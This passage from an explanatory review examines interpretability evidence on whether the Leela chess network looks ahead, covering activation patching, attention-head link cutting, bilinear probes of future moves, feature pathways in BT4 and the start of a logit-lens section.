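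Cruz split the puzzles further and patched the heads separately for each type. Among three-move puzzles, the largest effect for any head and type is an average reduction of 0.73. It comes from patching L12H12 in puzzles where the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player then moves elsewhere. Within that type, cutting the link matters most when the third move gives checkmate. The running example has all these features, so it is close to the most favourable case for L12H12.

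When all three moves go to different squares, no single head has a strong effect. Patching the 3rd move's target square still has a moderate effect in those puzzles, so information from that square must be reaching the move's score. Several weaker routes in parallel would explain both results.

Cruz then examined the four heads with the next-largest effects, mainly in lines of five moves.

| Head | What cutting its links shows | Where it matters |
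|---|---|---|
| L12H12 | carries information from the 3rd-move to the 1st-move target | sacrifices followed by a move elsewhere, above all with mate |
| L12H17 | carries information between the same two squares | longer lines without mate, especially if the 5th move returns to the 1st-move square |
| L13H3 | same direction, smaller effect | some five-move lines in which the 4th move shares a square with the 3rd or the 5th |
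| L11H10 and L11H13 | very little effect | unclear |

When the 5th move goes to the same square as the 1st, the network depends more on head L12H17 than on head L12H12. Patching L12H17 has little effect in three-move puzzles. Cruz takes the contrast between the two heads as a sign that the network uses different mechanisms for mating and non-mating tactics.

L11H10 and L11H13 are harder to interpret. Patching their outputs changes the result in some puzzles, for example when all three moves land on one square, but cutting their links between the line's squares has little effect. They may work through squares that no move in the line touches, or their contribution may be indirect. Sandmann and colleagues found matching results on puzzles that the network fails to solve, where L12H17 and L13H3 behave like L12H12 and the two layer-11 heads show no visible effect.

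Some of Cruz's results don't fit a clear division of roles among the heads. In one type of five-move line, L12H12 "seems to be doing something else entirely", and in two types of seven-move line it appears to move information between squares he could not identify. In other types, no particular head has a clear effect. Some of the groups are small, since Cruz included any type with more than about 50 puzzles. The general finding that the heads' roles vary with the tactic is therefore better supported than the exact role of any head in a rare type.

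### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

L12H12 could move information about a mate on h4 to g6, but the network must first determine that a rook on h4 would give mate. Jenner and colleagues propose that it does this partly with piece-movement heads, whose attention follows the moves of one kind of piece. In a knight head, for instance, each square attends mainly to the squares a knight's move away.

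The team looked through attention patterns in random positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. These 78 heads, out of the network's 360, are spread fairly evenly over the layers. The team also found weaker signs of heads for other pieces but left them out. Pawns move differently when they capture, and separate heads seem to cover captures and advances. King heads are hard to study because few puzzles begin with a king move. Queens seem to have a handful of heads at most, probably because the network can combine rook and bishop heads for them.

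Piece-movement heads would be useful even to a network that never looked ahead. According to the blog post, if a square holds a result about a bishop, that result may matter to every square the bishop can reach. A network also needs the same links to work out which pieces attack each other now, and its input already encodes which squares pieces can move between. The existence of these heads is therefore not evidence of look-ahead. The question is whether the network also uses them for a piece that has not moved yet.

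The test blocks information from leaving the 3rd-move target square, but only in the attention heads that match the piece making the 3rd move.

1. The 3rd move is a rook move to h4, so the experimenter selects the 29 rook heads.
2. In each of them, the experimenter zeroes the entries with which other squares read from h4. The entry for h8, where the black king stands, is among them.
3. The entry with which d4 reads from h4 stays in place. The rook starts from d4, so the network can still represent the move itself.

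If the network uses rook heads to work out what a rook on h4 would attack, this should hide the checkmate and leave the rook move available. The network should then favor the knight sacrifice less. Rook heads probably don't carry the result from h4 to g6, however, because no rook move connects those squares. The result would have to travel through a different kind of head, such as L12H12, or by way of a third square.

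The running example only illustrates the procedure. For the measurements, Jenner and colleagues used puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the 3rd move, so that there would still be consequences to work out after it. This excludes puzzles that end in mate on the 3rd move.

In 60% of the puzzles tested, the cut lowers the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5. The paper compares this with two controls:

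- cutting the links out of the same square in the heads for the other piece types, such as bishop and knight heads when the 3rd move is a rook move;
- cutting the links out of a random square.

Cutting links out of an important square in the heads for other kinds of piece has little effect, as does removing a comparable set of links elsewhere on the board. The damage therefore depends on the combination of the right square and the right kind of piece. As with L12H12, the value head gives a similar result.

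The 60% is not directly comparable with the 10% for L12H12. The rook version of the cut removes 63 entries in each of 29 heads, a total of 1,827 links spread over many layers, whereas the L12H12 test removes only one link, so the rook cut's effect should be larger.

The controls also don't rule out the possibility that cutting the rook heads removes information about the present board along with any about the future. The rows and columns through the square a rook is about to move to may already matter, for example because the rook is attacking an enemy piece there. The control that cuts other pieces' heads would not detect this, because the rook's present relation to the square also runs along a row or column. A closer control would use a square that the same rook can reach now but does not move to in the solution. Jenner and colleagues say that these heads probably serve many simpler functions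 unrelated to look-ahead, and that many heads outside the three groups are probably involved in look-ahead.

This result covers more puzzles than the L12H12 result. When the first two moves land on different squares, the piece-movement cut has a weaker effect, but still a larger one than its controls.

### What a cut can exaggerate or miss

Cutting a link sets its attention weight to zero, which is unusual for a weight that is normally large. The weights for a receiving square normally add up to 1, so if g6 reads from h4 with a weight of 0.6, g6's remaining weights in that head add up to only 0.4 after the cut. No real position produces this state, and later layers might respond to the missing input rather than to the loss of information about h4.

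Sandmann and colleagues ran a control on 2,068 puzzles that the network fails, but in which the correct move is still the top choice just before the last layer and patching shows an effect on the 3rd-move target. Cutting the 3rd-to-1st link in L12H12 stopped the correct move from being the top choice in 29.9% of them, while cutting the head's largest other entry did so in only 5.8%. The size of the removed entry alone therefore doesn't explain the damage. The control is not exact, because the largest other entry may feed a square unrelated to the move.

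The same experiment gives the clearest measure of what single cuts miss. L13H3 sits one layer after L12H12. When the experimenter cuts the link in layer 12, the vector on the 3rd-move target stays intact, and L13H3 can still read it and pass the information on. Sandmann and colleagues therefore cut the corresponding links in both heads:

| Links cut | Correct move loses first place | Log odds fall by more than 1 |
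|---|---|---|
| L12H12 only | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| largest other entry in each of the two heads | 7.5% | 1.7% |

Also cutting the link in L13H3 raises the share of affected puzzles by about half. In these additional puzzles, L13H3 had been a partial backup, so the link would have seemed unnecessary if only L12H12 had been tested.

Even after both cuts, information can still reach the 1st-move target through an earlier layer or through a third square. Sandmann and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as lower bounds on how often the network needs look-ahead information to keep ranking the correct move first. The same caution applies to the 10% that Jenner and colleagues found with a single cut. In the remaining puzzles, the network may not have used information about the 3rd move, or it may have received it by another path.

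## Reading future moves from the network's activations

The patching and link-cutting experiments show that information on h4 supports the knight move to g6, but they don't show what that information is. It could identify h4 as the square where the rook will land two plies later, or it could be less specific, such as a sign that the black king is exposed along the h-column. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a small model, called a probe, to predict the 3rd move from the network's activations.

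### What a successful probe shows

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes two separate training stages. Researchers first train a network on its own task. They then run it on a set of inputs, store its activations, and train a second model to predict some property of each input from those activations. If the second model does well on new inputs, the activations contain information about that property that the second model can extract.

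The original network plays no part in the second stage, so the probe's accuracy cannot show whether the network uses the information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports an experiment on synthetic data where one property varied at random and was irrelevant to the network's task. Probes still recovered that property with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks performed the task equally well but kept less of the irrelevant information.

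A probe can also compute a future move itself instead of reading it from the activations. A full chess engine used as a probe could find the 3rd move from any activations that encoded the board position, so its success would not be evidence that Leela had computed that move. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with controls.

### A probe shaped like an attention head

Jenner and colleagues took the form of their probe from the attention head L12H12. An attention head multiplies the receiving square's vector by a query matrix W_Q and the sending square's vector by a key matrix W_K. Each multiplication reduces 768 numbers to 32. Leaving aside a constant factor and the adjustment from smolgen, the score for receiving square i and sending square j is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists:

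score(i, j) = (W_K h_j)ᵀ (W_Q h_i)

In L12H12 this score is often high when i is the 1st-move target and j is the 3rd-move target, so a formula of this kind can identify the 3rd-move target given the 1st-move target. The team trained new matrices of the same shape instead of using the head's own scores as predictions, because Leela's training did not optimise the head for that task.

The probe works in two steps. It first looks for the square where the 3rd move lands:

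Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y [ (U h_y)ᵀ (V h_t₁) + c ]

- t₁ and t₃ are the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, and y is any of the 64 squares. The experimenters take t₁ from Leela's policy output.
- h_y and h_t₁ are the vectors on those squares after the layer under test.
- U and V are learned matrices of 32 × 768 numbers, which play the parts of W_K and W_Q, and c is a learned bias.
- softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities that add up to 1, as it does for attention weights.

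The second step finds the source square s₃ in the same way, with its own matrices:

Pr(s₃ = y | t₃) = softmax_y [ (U′ h_y)ᵀ (V′ h_t₃) + c′ ]

In the running example, the first step compares the vector on g6 with the vector on every square, and it is right if h4 gets the highest score. The second step starts from h4 and is right if it picks d4, where the rook stands. Jenner and colleagues train the second step on the true target squares but test it on the first step's predictions, so an error in the first step usually makes the second step wrong too.

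Such a probe is bilinear because its score is linear in each of the two vectors. Smolgen also contributes to L12H12's actual attention scores, but Jenner and colleagues found that the query-key part was enough to predict the target square of the third move.

### Accuracy by layer

The team trained a separate probe for each of the 15 layers on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the other 30%, or about 6,750 puzzles. Accuracy in predicting the 3rd move's target square mostly rises through the network and peaks at 92 ± 1% after layer 12. The margin accounts for variation between five training runs and the limited number of test puzzles. Changing the training settings or the number 32 made almost no difference. The paper's abstract gives 92% as the accuracy for predicting the move, but that figure is for predicting its target square.

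Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original network and reached 90% on puzzles it solves, so the result does not depend on the finetuning. On puzzles that the network solves only at an intermediate layer, they reached up to 79%.

Patching the 3rd-move target has its largest effect around layers 10 and 11, and the probe works best slightly later. This is probably because L12H12 passes information to g6 in layer 12, after which the probe can draw on both of the squares it compares and the network has less need of the information on h4. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found the same order in pretrained language models adapted to tasks such as counting brackets. Probes were most accurate several layers after the point where removing the probe's direction did the most damage. Peak probe accuracy therefore does not show which layer uses the information.

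The peak also does not show how much each of the two vectors contributes. The probe could succeed largely because the vector on h4 marks that square as important, with the vector on g6 contributing little. A probe that scored each square from its own vector alone would help to test this.

### What the untrained copy rules out

As a control, Jenner and colleagues trained the same probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. It reached 15 ± 2% accuracy, compared with 1.6% for guessing uniformly among the 64 squares. The probe can beat uniform guessing because the random network's activations still contain scrambled information about the position, and because some squares are more likely targets than others. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes also extracted a good deal of information from untrained language networks.

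The gap between 15% and 92% shows that the probe does not compute the 3rd move by itself from a scrambled board. Training the network must have made that move much easier to extract from its activations.

The untrained copy has learned no chess, so this control cannot show what kind of knowledge made the difference. The gap includes the effect of everything useful that Leela learned about attacks, undefended pieces and exposed kings. If the network marked squares from which a check would be dangerous, the probe might predict h4 even though nothing in the activations represented the rook moving there. A weaker but trained network, or a hand-computed list of attacks and defences, would be a more demanding baseline.

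In the running example, a probe that looked only for the best rook move currently available would miss rook to h4, because the knight on f4 blocks the rook's path. Sandmann and colleagues list the probabilities of all legal moves in this position, and rook to h4 is not among them. In other puzzles the 3rd move may already be legal, and Jenner and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for puzzles where it is legal and puzzles where it is not.

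The experiment needs puzzles with one predictable 3rd move, so the filter kept only those. The 92% result is therefore limited to positions in which the line is almost fixed.

In a forced line, the 3rd move is also closely tied to other features of the position. The same weakness that makes the knight sacrifice work also makes the rook's move to h4 decisive. The probe could therefore succeed either because the network represents the rook's future move or because it has learned to associate this type of position with that square.

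Memorisation is a smaller concern. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), test for it by giving each word an arbitrary label, which a probe can learn only by heart. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents this as a way to judge probe accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that linear and bilinear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones at similar accuracy when identifying parts of speech, which supports using the simple kind of probe applied to Leela. Their test is hard to apply to chess because it relies on the same words appearing in both training and testing. Whole chess positions rarely recur, so testing on unseen puzzles already protects well against memorised answers.

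### The fifth and seventh moves

Cruz extended the probes to longer lines. In one set of seven-move puzzles, the opponent captures on the square of the 1st move and every later move lands on a new square. Probe accuracy falls from the 3rd move to the 5th and again to the 7th, where it is low and only slightly better than on a randomly initialised network. Patching also has a smaller effect that far ahead.

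For all these moves, accuracy rises through the layers and drops sharply at the last one. Cruz suggests that the output heads need information about the present move and have little use for later ones. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a compatible pattern in a newer Leela network. They broke its computation into small components, weakened these one at a time, and found that the information deciding a move gathers on that move's source and target squares over successive layers.

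The low figure for the 7th move has more than one possible cause. Cruz had only about 2,200 seven-move puzzles across all patterns, so each of his probes had far fewer training examples than those of Jenner and colleagues. He also required Leela to give at least 50% probability to each of the first three moves, but set no minimum for the later moves. The opponent may have more than one reasonable 4th or 6th move, which would leave the 7th undetermined, or Leela may rate a different continuation above the recorded one. The result therefore does not establish a limit at seven moves, but the narrow margin over the random network is also only weak evidence that Leela represents moves that far ahead.

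### The opponent's replies

To test whether the opponent's moves can be read from the network's activations, Cruz used puzzles in which all five moves go to different squares. When the first two moves share a target square, as in the running example, the 1st move is enough to identify the target of the 2nd.

The probes predict both players' target squares with high accuracy, which generally peaks at layer 13. In the patching experiments, by contrast, a separate target square for the 2nd or 4th move never had a significant direct effect.

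Part of the probes' accuracy on the 2nd move requires little chess knowledge, since probes on the random network are also notably better for the first two moves than for later ones. Cruz suggests common patterns in chess openings as a reason. Another may be that the first two moves depend more directly on the current position, which an untrained network's activations still contain information about. The improvement over the random network is therefore a better measure of what Leela has learned about the reply than raw accuracy.

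The 4th move is harder to read than the 5th, although the 5th comes later. This may be because Lichess guarantees a single winning move only for the player solving the puzzle. At the 4th move, the opponent may have several equally hopeless replies that all allow the same 5th move. The recorded 4th move would then be partly arbitrary, and no probe could predict it reliably, even if the network built up the line one move at a time and stored each move equally clearly.

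Leela's activations may contain information about the reply that the network doesn't use to choose its present move, like the irrelevant property in the synthetic experiment. This is one of several possible explanations for why the reply can be read from the activations even though patching has weak effects.

Alternatively, patching may miss information that the network uses, because the filter favours obvious replies, which probably stay the same in the altered copy. Running the trained probe on both positions would test this. If it predicts the same reply in each, swapping the vectors probably did not remove the information. This explanation is more convincing for the 2nd move than for the 4th, because the filter did not require the 4th move to be obvious.

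The network may also store the reply in more than one place. Jiang gives the example of a network that holds two copies of the same answer. If the experimenter deletes the copy a probe uses, a newly trained probe can read the other. When Jiang deleted the single direction used by a probe in small sequence models, a new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs. Patching a square in Leela is more thorough because it replaces the whole vector, but it leaves any copies on other squares intact.

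A fourth possibility is that Leela uses information about the opponent's options, such as which squares the opponent guards, rather than a specific future move. This information could influence Leela's decision and also help a probe predict the opponent's reply, even if the network doesn't store the reply on its target square. Lin and colleagues examined a position in which White has mate in one, but the network gives the mating move a probability of only 28.8%. They found that the squares guarded by Black's rook affected the network's assessment of that move. Because they studied one position in a different Leela network, their finding makes this mechanism plausible but doesn't show that it explains Cruz's result.

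### Connecting the probe to the choice of move

Jenner told Filan that if the probe were the only evidence, he would be "pretty worried" about any claim concerning the network's mechanism. The probe's evidence is correlational, although it clearly concerns future moves. The interventions show that the activations they change influence the output, but connecting that influence to future moves requires an argument.

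Each method therefore makes up for a weakness in the other. Patching shows that the 3rd-move target square matters to the network's choice of its current move, and the probe shows that the activations identify that square as the later target. If the network didn't use its information about the 3rd move, the large patching effect would need another explanation. It would also be a coincidence for patching to do the most damage on the square the probe can identify if the damage were only general.

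The two methods may still be detecting different information. The vector on h4 has 768 numbers and can hold many facts at once, so the probe might read one fact while the patching effect comes from another.

To close this gap, an experimenter has to remove the information the probe detects and see whether the network chooses a different move. Elazar and colleagues developed this approach for language models in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). Jenner's team tried a simple version on Leela, subtracting the probe's direction from the activations. This often harmed performance, but random changes did similar harm, so the effect was not specific to the future move. The team also had no result showing that adding a vector taken from the probe made Leela choose a particular different move. Such a result would have been much stronger evidence.

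Jiang's results suggest that the failure of the subtraction test is weak evidence either way, because removing one direction can leave the information in place. A more thorough test removes directions repeatedly until no new probe can recover the information, then compares the resulting damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, this procedure reduced relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while the random removals reduced it by less than 0.03. For Leela, the corresponding measure would be the fall in the knight move's log odds once no probe can recover h4. The procedure would first need to be adapted, because it removes only what a linear probe can read from one vector, and the chess probe compares two.

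## Longer lines and alternative lines

The experiments so far followed a single line of play and mostly examined only its 3rd move. Cruz extended the patching experiments of Jenner and colleagues to the 5th and 7th moves and to puzzles with two promising first moves. Lin and colleagues later traced the computation behind competing moves in BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network.

### Labels for longer puzzles

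Cruz labels longer puzzles in the same way as three-move ones, with the next digit for each new target square. The label 11223, for example, describes a line of five moves:

1. White moves a piece to square 1.
2. Black captures it there, so the second digit is also 1.
3. White moves a piece to a new square, square 2.
4. Black captures that piece too, which repeats the 2.
5. White moves to another new square, square 3.

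The label 11233 differs only in the 4th move. Black moves a piece to square 3 instead of capturing on square 2, and White then captures that piece. The running example, with its knight sacrifice and rook mate, has the label 112.

Patching the 5th-move target has a strong effect in 11223 puzzles and a slight one in 11233 puzzles. This matches Cruz's ranking for three-move puzzles, where the 3rd-move target matters most in 112, less in 123 and least in 122. The last three digits of 11223 have the same form as 112, because White loses a piece on one square and then moves elsewhere. The last three digits of 11233 have the same form as 122.

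Other five-move groups give the same order. When the first two moves go to different squares, the effect of the 5th-move target is smallest for 12344, larger for 12345 and largest for 12334. At the 7th move, the effect is smallest for 1123344, as expected, but about equal for 1123345 and 1123334. The 3rd-move target should matter most in 11223, less in 12334 and least in 12223, but Cruz measured about the same effect in all three.

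Cruz concludes that the network applies similar mechanisms at different points in a line, rather than having learned a separate rule for each distance. The attention head L12H12 is consistent with this, because in 11223 puzzles it carries information directly from the 5th-move target to the 1st-move target. This reuse makes it less likely that the 3rd-move results come from a large stock of memorised three-move tactics. However, it does not show how the network recognises a capture pattern that begins two moves ahead. The current positions of the pieces involved may already indicate the pattern.

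### How far ahead

Patching at the 7th-move target has a small but measurable effect in most groups. In the 1123456 puzzles, Cruz thinks the 7th move is probably at the limit of the network's look-ahead, and the probes for that move did little better than probes on a random network.

Two features of the experiment could make the look-ahead limit seem shorter than it is. Long puzzles are scarce, so Cruz relaxed the filter for them. The weak network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, compared with 5% in his shorter puzzles, and the opponent's first reply no longer had to be obvious. Easier puzzles tend to show weaker patching effects at any distance.

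The other problem is that each altered position has to make the 1st move bad, but can do so by disrupting any part of the line. An extra pawn that blocks the 3rd move may leave the information about the 7th move's square almost unchanged, so patching that square has little effect. A longer line can be disrupted in more places, so the average effect of patching a distant move's square would tend to shrink even if the network stored every move equally well.

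Results on checkmate puzzles show no sharp limit at seven moves. Lin and colleagues tested BT4 without search on these puzzles from Lichess, using 20,000 positions for each length except the longest, which had 5,000.

| Puzzle | Length in single moves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| mate in one | 1 | 99.6% |
| mate in two | 3 | 97.0% |
| mate in three | 5 | 89.0% |
| mate in four | 7 | 77.6% |
| mate in five | 9 | 70.7% |

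Accuracy declines steadily but is still above 70% at nine moves. BT4 is larger than the network Cruz studied, and a correct answer does not show how the network reached it. For example, the first move of a long mating attack is often a forcing check, which a network might favour without representing the mate.

### Two promising first moves

To test for alternative lines, Cruz needed positions in which Leela hesitates between two moves and each leads to a predictable continuation. The main conditions were:

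- Leela gives each of the two first moves a probability of at least 30%.
- After either move, Leela gives at least 70% to a single reply, and then at least 70% to a single 3rd move.
- One of the two lines is the recorded solution, which is three moves long and does not end in mate.
- The two 1st-move targets and the two 3rd-move targets are four different squares.

Both first moves also had to be bad in the altered copy of each position. Of the 4,062,423 puzzles in the Lichess database, only about 600 met all the conditions.

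For the two lines, here called A and B, Cruz patched one square at a time and measured the log odds of each line's first move. Patching B's 1st-move target strongly raised the odds of A's first move, which is expected because the policy head reads B's score partly from that square. Patching B's 3rd-move target often raised the odds of A's first move too, and the same happened with A and B swapped.

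These effects are smaller than in puzzles with one line. Cruz attributes much of the difference to the probability already being split between two moves. The split was also noticeably uneven in half to two thirds of the puzzles. The four groups he plots results for are also small, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles.

A's odds can rise without the two lines interacting inside the network. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 45% and all other moves share 10%. If a patch lowers B's score by 1 and changes no other score, A's probability rises to 63% and its log odds rise by about 0.73, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Cruz's result could come entirely from this conversion of scores into probabilities, with information about B's 3rd move supporting B's first move just as it does in a puzzle with one line.

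Even on that reading, the result suggests that the network holds information about a line it may not choose. However, both 3rd-move targets would still show an effect on average if the network represented only line A in some puzzles and only line B in others. Measuring both effects within each puzzle would show whether this happens.

The attention head L12H12 mostly handles the two lines separately, carrying information from each 3rd-move target to the 1st-move target of the same line. Cruz found no suitable puzzles on Lichess in which both first moves lead to mate, so he composed some by hand. In these, the head also linked the 3rd-move square of one line to the 1st-move square of the other. Leela sometimes chose neither mate, even in fairly simple positions, so the composed puzzles may be unlike anything in its training.

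### What a comparison would need

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) use a stricter standard in their study of planning in other networks, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. To count as planning, an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. Cruz's test addresses whether the network forms plans and whether they influence its actions, but it does not show that the network evaluates where each line ends and prefers the better outcome.

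One way to test this would be to patch the target square of B's 3rd move with information from a position in which line B turns out better. If the square holds an evaluation of the line, the network should favor B's first move more. If the square only marks that a certain move is coming, the patch should have little effect.

Jenner told Filan about a related, unpublished trial that his team ran on a few puzzles. Each puzzle had two first moves that start a mating sequence, and the team measured the network's evaluation of the position. The evaluation stayed high when the team disturbed one of the moves, but disturbing both lowered it by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Jenner compared this to a logical "or" or a maximum, since either mate is enough to win.

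This is closer to a comparison of outcomes than Cruz's test is, because the value head gives one assessment of the whole position, so competition between moves in the policy cannot produce the effect. But simple addition could. Suppose each mating line adds 4 to the log odds of winning, starting from 0. With both lines intact, the chance of winning is 99.97%. Removing one leaves 98%, and removing both leaves 50%. Measured as a probability, the evaluation would stay high until both lines were gone, even though the network never took a maximum. Measuring in log odds would separate the two explanations.

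Jenner also told Filan that his team's experiments fit more than one algorithm. The network might start from a desirable future checkmate and look for a move that prepares it, without comparing candidate moves by their consequences. Or it might evaluate each available move by its best follow-up.

### Tracing each candidate move in BT4

Lin and colleagues broke all of BT4's computation into small components, called features, and looked for the ones that matter to each candidate move. In patching, by contrast, the experimenter chooses a square in advance. BT4 has 15 layers, like the network in the earlier experiments, but it uses 1,024 numbers to represent each square and has 32 attention heads in each layer.

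They trained two substitutes for every layer, one for the feed-forward network and one for attention. Each has 16,384 features, of which at most 30 can be active on a square. The feed-forward substitute, a transcoder, computes

z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

Here x is the vector that enters the feed-forward network on one square, and z lists the feature activations, with all but the 30 largest set to zero. The output ŷ approximates the original network's output. W_E, W_D, b_E and b_D are learned. Because so few features are active at once, each is more likely to have a meaning a person can recognise.

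The attention substitute splits the heads into features that each carry a single number between squares:

z_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

The term α_ij v_j is square j's contribution to the feature's activation on square i. In one such feature, the square where a bishop stands contributes to the activation on the squares the bishop can reach.

Lin and colleagues checked their descriptions of selected features against written rules. A feature for enemy knights was active only on enemy knights, but a feature for squares where the player's queen or rook can give mate matched its rule in only 64.5% of the cases where it was active. The substitutes account for more than 60% of the variance in each module's output, so the analysis could miss a sizeable part of the computation in the worst-fitting layers.

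To trace a move, the researchers remove one feature's contribution at a time from the residual stream and record the change in the move's probability. They keep the features with the largest effects, then measure how much removing an earlier feature changes each later one. The resulting network of features and links is the move's pathway.

For the two most probable moves in a position, they compared the 100 most influential features of each:

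overlap = features in both sets / features in either set

| Positions | Mean overlap | Shared features out of 100, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| all | 7.05% | 13 |
| confident: top two moves at least 80 percentage points apart | 1.63% | 3 |
| undecided: at most 20 points apart | 8.39% | 15 |
| both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| randomly chosen features | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

Different moves therefore depend mostly on different features, though they share far more features than they would by chance. Features also affect each other mostly within the same move's pathway. In confident positions, removing a feature changes later features in its own pathway by 67.1% on average and those in the other move's pathway by 1.8%. Lin and colleagues call these measures cohesion and coupling, respectively, and describe the network as reasoning about candidate moves in parallel.

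The measure of influence may exaggerate the separation. A feature that raises the probability of one leading move tends to lower that of the other, because the probabilities add up to 1. To the extent that each set consists of features that support its move, the two sets will tend to differ even if both moves depend on the same calculation. It would be better to compare effects on the moves' raw scores. The 67.1% and 1.8% also come from positions where the second move has a probability of at most 10%, so it is hardly an alternative.

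One of their examples uses the same moves as the running puzzle, a knight sacrifice on g6 and a rook mate on h4. The pathway for the knight move includes a group of features on h4 that represent the rook's attack, and attention features pass this information to g6. The example therefore shows the same look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues reported, in a different Leela network and without h4 being chosen in advance.

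The pathway also contains information that the black pawn on h7 guards g6. That pawn captures the knight, so the example supports the earlier suggestion that Leela may account for the opponent's reply by representing which squares the opponent guards.

### A missed mate in one

Lin and colleagues closely study the earlier position in which BT4 gives a mate in one a probability of only 28.8%. White's queen on h3, supported by a bishop on d3, can give checkmate by taking the pawn on h7. A black knight on g7 blocks the black rook on f7 from reaching h7. BT4 gives 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7, so without search it would miss the mate.

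They intervened on several features and also removed White's pawn on g2 from the board.

| Intervention | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| none | 28.8% |
| cut the links from d3 to h7 in three features for bishop moves | 23.4% |
| subtract twice the contribution of those features | 0.7% |
| copy the "guarded by an enemy rook" feature from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| remove the white pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7% |
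| remove the feature that detects this pawn | 90.6% |

The bishop and rook interventions show that the network uses facts that decide whether the mate works. The bishop must protect the queen on h7, and the rook must not be able to capture it. Copying the rook feature to h7 also switched off later features for a queen attack there. The fall to 0.7% is harder to interpret. Subtracting a feature's contribution once removes it, but subtracting it twice reverses its sign, which may put the network in a state that never occurs in play. Lin and colleagues justify subtracting twice by noting that features in several layers carry nearly the same information, so removing one leaves that information in the others.

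The g2 pawn has no part in the mate, yet removing it makes the mating move the clear first choice. The mating move's raw score rises from 2.04 to 3.59, while the pawn capture's falls from 2.26 to −2.29 and the queen capture's from 1.95 to −1.42. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the alternatives' lower scores. The pawn guards White's queen on h3, and Lin and colleagues suggest that without it the network treats the queen as unprotected and favours moving it. That would fit the fall in the pawn capture's score but not the fall in the queen capture's.

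Lin and colleagues conclude that the network overvalues defence. They argue that the g2 pawn makes White's position look stable, which reduces the network's sensitivity to an immediate win. Sandmann and colleagues report a related preference for safe moves in the last layers of the older network. But direct tests of Lin and colleagues' explanation showed small effects. Steering a feature linked to the queen's protection raised the probability of the mating move by 3.6 percentage points, and copying a feature for rook threats from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points. Removing the pawn feature raised the probability of the mating move by about 62 points, so most of that change remains unexplained.

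No move is better than checkmate, so a network that accurately compared the outcomes of lines would choose the mate whatever the alternatives were worth. In this case, whether the network found the mate depended on the alternatives' scores. Such failures are rare (BT4 is 99.6% accurate on mates in one), but they are more consistent with a network that weighs many considerations for each move than with one that reliably picks the line with the best outcome.

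### Do separate pathways amount to search?

Separate pathways are equally compatible with search, where a program evaluates each line on its own before choosing between them, and with learned rules that score each move independently. In either case, Leela's design makes separate pathways more likely, because the policy head scores each move from its starting and destination squares.

The final step, which turns scores into probabilities, compares all the legal moves. If that counts as comparing lines, a network that looks ahead along two lines and scores both first moves is searching in a weak sense. But any policy network makes this comparison, even one that never represents a future move. Showing that the network searches in a stronger sense would require evidence that it rejects or revises a line because of where the line leads.

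Bush and colleagues used probes to follow plans as they formed in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. In one example, the network first extended a short route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the short route was blocked.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) traces how this happens in the weights of a network of the same type. Certain groups of activations, called path channels, mark the direction in which a box will move from each square. Learned connections extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a failed path and erase its last steps so that another path can form. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

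Interventions support this description. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Neither Cruz nor Lin and colleagues report a comparable mechanism in Leela, by which one line would suppress another or a bad ending would erase the moves that lead to it.

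The Sokoban network may learn such a mechanism more easily because it runs the same layers three times before each action and keeps its activations from one action to the next, so it can revise a plan over time. Leela makes a single pass through 15 layers and keeps no activations between moves.

A full search must compare the opponent's replies as well as the player's own moves, because the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player. The puzzles in these patching experiments mostly leave the opponent one obvious reply, so they cannot test whether Leela makes this comparison. A suitable position would have a tempting first move that works against the natural reply but fails against a less obvious one. If Leela rejects the move because of the less obvious reply, disrupting the information about that reply should make the network more likely to play the move.

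## Solutions found in middle layers and then overridden

Jenner and colleagues tested Leela on puzzles it solves. In those puzzles, the network would play the same move whether look-ahead settled the choice or only added support for it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied puzzles the network fails, where the two possibilities can be distinguished. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, the first version of their study, was posted in August 2025 and described how the preferred move changes from layer to layer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, the heavily revised version of November 2026, adds interventions on puzzles where an intermediate layer ranks the correct move first but the final output does not.

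### Reading a move before the last layer

The study relies on the logit lens, a technique that a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. It applies the network's output step to the vectors from an intermediate layer, which gives the output the network would produce if it stopped there. In a language model, the calculation for layer ℓ is

logits_ℓ = W_U h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the vector after that layer and W_U is the matrix that turns the last vector into a score for every word. In Leela the policy head takes the place of W_U and reads the vectors of all 64 squares.

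Leela's use of layer normalisation complicates this. Layer normalisation rescales a vector x by subtracting the mean μ of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation σ. It then multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ and adds a learned bias β:

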